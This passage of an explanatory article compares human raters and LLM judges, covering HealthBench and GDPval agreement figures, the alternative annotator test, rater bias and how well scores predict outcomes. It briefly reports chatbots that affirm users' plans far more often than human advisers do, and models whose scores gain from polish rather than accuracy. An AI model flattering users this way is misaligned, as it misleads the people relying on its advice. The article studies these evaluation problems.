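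Professionals reward appearance as well as accuracy. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mostly to check its files and layout, its win rate rose by about five percentage points. Clients value tidy presentation, so this may well be a real improvement, but the win rate is not a measure of accuracy.

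HealthBench, which OpenAI also published in 2025, uses criteria written by physicians. An LLM judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and OpenAI checked its decisions against those of physicians. The usual measure of agreement is *macro F1*, which has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to recognising criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it doesn't.

| Source | Who was compared with physicians | Macro F1 |
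|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original figure | GPT-4.1 | 0.709 |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a repeat on 3,000 responses | GPT-4.1 | 0.707 |
| *MeditronFO* (2026) | Gemma 4, an open model from Google | 0.698 |
| *MeditronFO* | Other physicians | 0.672 |

On these figures, an LLM judge matches a physician about as well as another physician does. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, examined 52 cases from the same data and found higher agreement between physicians (0.728) than for LLM judges (0.667 to 0.674). The other figure in the table for agreement between physicians comes from 3,671 conversations, so it deserves more weight.

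These checks cover only the 34 general criteria that many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and 85 per cent of its 41,180 criteria applied to only one conversation. The physicians' decisions provide little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 handles these single-conversation criteria.

Users know what they wanted and whether the answer worked, which neither lay raters nor experts can see. But what users have heard about a model also affects their scores. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. An introductory page described the model accurately, as a better model or as a worse one. Before using it, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of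 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. Raters who don't know which model they are scoring avoid this effect, unless they recognise its style.

### When the model knows more than the rater

A rater who holds an outdated belief will mark down a correct answer that contradicts it. This matters more as models improve, because the rater is wrong in a growing share of disagreements with the model.

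Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, a rater is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 86 per cent of the questions, and in about two-thirds of their disagreements the rater will be wrong. If the model improves to 99 per cent, its accuracy as judged by the rater will rise only from 86 to 89 per cent, although it now makes a fifth as many errors. Even a perfect model would score only 90 per cent.

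Detailed criteria can help, but how much depends on what they ask.

| Test | What experts decided | How often two experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which piece of work was better | 71% |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Whether an answer met a medical criterion | 75.6% |
| *MKA* (2026) | Whether professional work passed a specific check | 99.8% |

The *MKA* criteria, which cover calculated values, required fields, formatting rules and the like, leave less room for opinion than the medical criteria do. When two physicians applied the medical criteria to the same answers in *JHealthBench-L*, their total scores for a case differed by an average of 0.235 out of a maximum of 1, which is a large difference for any decision about a single answer.

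A financial report could pass every check and still recommend a foolish investment. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one, so that fluent writing can't make up for a false statement. They acknowledge that this method can't measure how coherent the answer is.

A reliable reference also helps, because the rater can look up the dose instead of remembering it. If the reference is wrong, though, every rater will make the same mistake. The benefit of extra time is less clear. GDPval's professionals spent over an hour on each comparison and still disagreed in 29 per cent of cases, but some of those disagreements may have been about taste, which more time wouldn't settle.

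### A test for replacing raters with LLM judges

LLM judges are much faster and cheaper than people, so projects often have to choose between a few human scores and many automatic ones. The *alternative annotator test*, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, checks whether a project can justify replacing human raters with an LLM. It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

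1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how closely the LLM's score matches the remaining raters' scores, and how closely the left-out rater's score does.
3. Find the share of items on which the LLM came at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater came at least as close as the LLM. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because people cost more. Then test whether the LLM's share is significantly larger than what remains.
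5. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The table shows an invented example with 100 items and an allowance of 0.20.

| Rater left out | LLM closer | Tie | Rater closer | LLM's share | Rater's share after the allowance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 45 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | LLM wins |
| B | 28 | 44 | 28 | 0.72 | 0.52 | LLM wins |
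| C | 20 | 45 | 35 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Not significant |

The LLM wins against two of the three raters and passes. Without the allowance it would win against none of them, because its lead over rater A is too small to be significant and it has no lead over the other two. The allowance can therefore determine whether an LLM passes, so a project should choose it before seeing any scores.

Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs with several kinds of instructions on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one combination passed. That is encouraging, but keeping the best of many combinations makes a lucky pass more likely. A project that does this should test the chosen combination again on new items.

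Passing the test can also mean little when nearly all scores are the same, as it did for the small model that gave almost every summary a 5. The test measures how closely an LLM matches the other raters, so if they all accept a confidently stated error as correct, an LLM that does the same will match them better than one that marks it as wrong.

### Where LLM judges match people and where they don't

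Some recent LLM judges agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), raters decided whether a chatbot had mentioned particular considerations. Two people agreed 72.9 per cent of the time, while a person and the LLM judge agreed 79.0 per cent of the time.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a far larger gap. The average correlation between pairs of its 16 experts was only 0.158, while the LLM judge's correlation with the average of all 16 was 0.715. This comparison is unfair to the experts because it measures each of them against one other person but the judge against an average. If the published correlation is typical of every pair, one expert's scores would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge's correlation is still much higher, but most scores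 were near the top of the scale, which makes any ranking less certain.

A fair comparison can also reverse the conclusion about an LLM judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared an LLM judge with the combined human scores, then compared a left-out rater with the remaining raters in the same way. For summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo did significantly worse than the left-out raters on every criterion, even for the items on which people agreed most.

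Other LLM judges are consistent but disagree with people. The two small models in Tiwari's study gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3 and 92.3 per cent of responses, yet their scores were only weakly related to people's. Several LLM judges can also agree with each other and still disagree with people. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between medical students and fictional patients, a different kind of rating work. Four versions of a small GPT model agreed well with each other, with intraclass correlations of 0.60 to 0.81, but their agreement with the human raters was below 0.20. A larger GPT model reached 0.41 to 0.57 with people, about the same as the 0.45 between the two human raters.

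In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an LLM judge scored documents from a workplace experiment. It gave an average of 13.8 on one task, where people gave 9.6, and 17.3 on the other, where people gave 11.8. Its weighted kappa with the human raters was −0.40 and −0.21. Higher scores alone would pull a weighted kappa towards zero but not below it, so the judge probably also tended to score documents higher when people scored them lower. The human raters were an uncertain standard, because their weighted kappa with each other was only 0.21.

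The same LLM judge can be good on one criterion and poor on another. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) compared how four LLM judges and three human experts scored replies to people seeking support. The table shows how closely the judges' average scores for nine models correlated with the experts' averages.

| Criterion | Correlation, lowest to highest judge | How much higher the judges scored, out of 5 |
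|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

The judges scored empathy too generously but mostly ranked the models as the experts did, so a correction could make their scores usable. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues conclude that safety still needs human oversight. That is sensible, though the low correlations may be partly due to how close the models' safety scores were. The experts' averages for the nine models ran only from 4.46 to 4.96, so minor disagreements can change the order.

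### Checking a judge against doubtful scores

Researchers validate LLM judges against human scores because they trust the human scores. If the human raters reward confidence and miss errors, a judge that matches their scores will have the same faults.

How well an LLM judge appears to perform can depend on whose scores it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) tested one LLM judge on summaries from SummEval that both experts and crowd workers had scored. The judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowd workers'. Using a judge 64 times as large didn't close the gap, and the experts' scores predicted the crowd workers' no better than the judge's did. The experts' scores distinguished between the systems that had written the summaries, while the crowd workers' scores depended mainly on which article was being summarised. This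 difference, which doesn't depend on the LLM judge, is a good reason to prefer the experts' scores as a standard for comparing systems.

The circularity matters less when readers' scores are the right standard. If a developer wants to know whether readers find a joke funny, a judge that predicts their scores is measuring the right thing. It also matters less when the developer can check the answer directly, as with a date. It matters most for questions such as whether legal advice is sound, where there is no quick check and the experts may be wrong.

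A defender of LLM judges can also argue that a judge's agreement with imperfect people is still evidence of its accuracy, and can even show that it is more accurate than they are. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that two people agree 72.9 per cent of the time and that a judge agrees with them 79.0 per cent of the time. If every mistake is independent and each question has two possible answers, each person must be right about 84 per cent of the time and the judge about 93 per cent.

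Agreement between the judge and the raters is weaker evidence of accuracy if their mistakes aren't independent. People trust confident wording, and reward models that developers train on people's preferences score it higher. If the judge and the raters make the same mistakes, their agreement rises without either becoming more accurate. A developer can test for this by having a specialist check a random sample of both their agreements and their disagreements against sources, since checking only the disagreements would miss every error they share.

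### Scores and what happens afterwards

Another way to judge scores is to see whether they predict how well people do with the model. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, people used a model to make images, write messages to an employer and invent funny acronyms, and GPT-5 scored the results. Better models led to better results, whatever the introductory page had said about them. But whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, while how well they did on the tasks didn't.

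Users' opinions of undersold models rose and their opinions of oversold ones fell, so they did notice something about the models' real ability. Morabito and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that users rate "the pitch, not the product". The finding is also about changes in opinion, and a user who expected an excellent model and got one has no reason to change their opinion.

High scores for advice don't necessarily mean that the advice affects people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot's advice much higher than human advice for quality and trustworthiness. Donations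 averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

There is no correct amount to give to charity, so this experiment can't show whose advice was better. It does suggest other reasons for the chatbot's high scores. The chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation and affirmed the person's plans 87 per cent of the time, while the human advisers wrote 65 words and affirmed the person's plans 47 per cent of the time. People who thought their adviser agreed with them also tended to find the adviser less manipulative.

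At work, a more practical outcome is the time a model saves, which Patwardhan and colleagues estimated from their experts' comparisons. GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times as fast as a professional. But someone has to spend an average of 109 minutes checking the result, and if it isn't good enough, the professional still has to do the task, which takes 404 minutes. Using GPT-5's win rate of 39 per cent, the researchers estimated that professionals would work only 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of comparisons, they would work more slowly, at 0.87 times their usual speed.

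These estimates assume that work that loses a comparison is unusable and that work that wins needs no correction. Other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23 per cent of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's work better than the human's, and in roughly half they judged it acceptable but weaker. They called it bad or catastrophic in only about 29 per cent. The true saving could therefore be larger. It could also be smaller, because the experts didn't review GPT-5's wins this way, and some of those may contain errors that nobody noticed. To find such errors, a company could record a score when it accepts a piece of work and count the corrections it makes over the next six months.

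Continued use is easier for a developer to measure but harder to interpret. The users who said they would return to sycophantic responses were stating an intention, and a developer can check its records to see whether such users do return. Some may return because the chatbot solved their problem, and others because it always agrees with them. For programming, a developer could tell these reasons apart by checking whether the user kept the code or came back an hour later with the same error.
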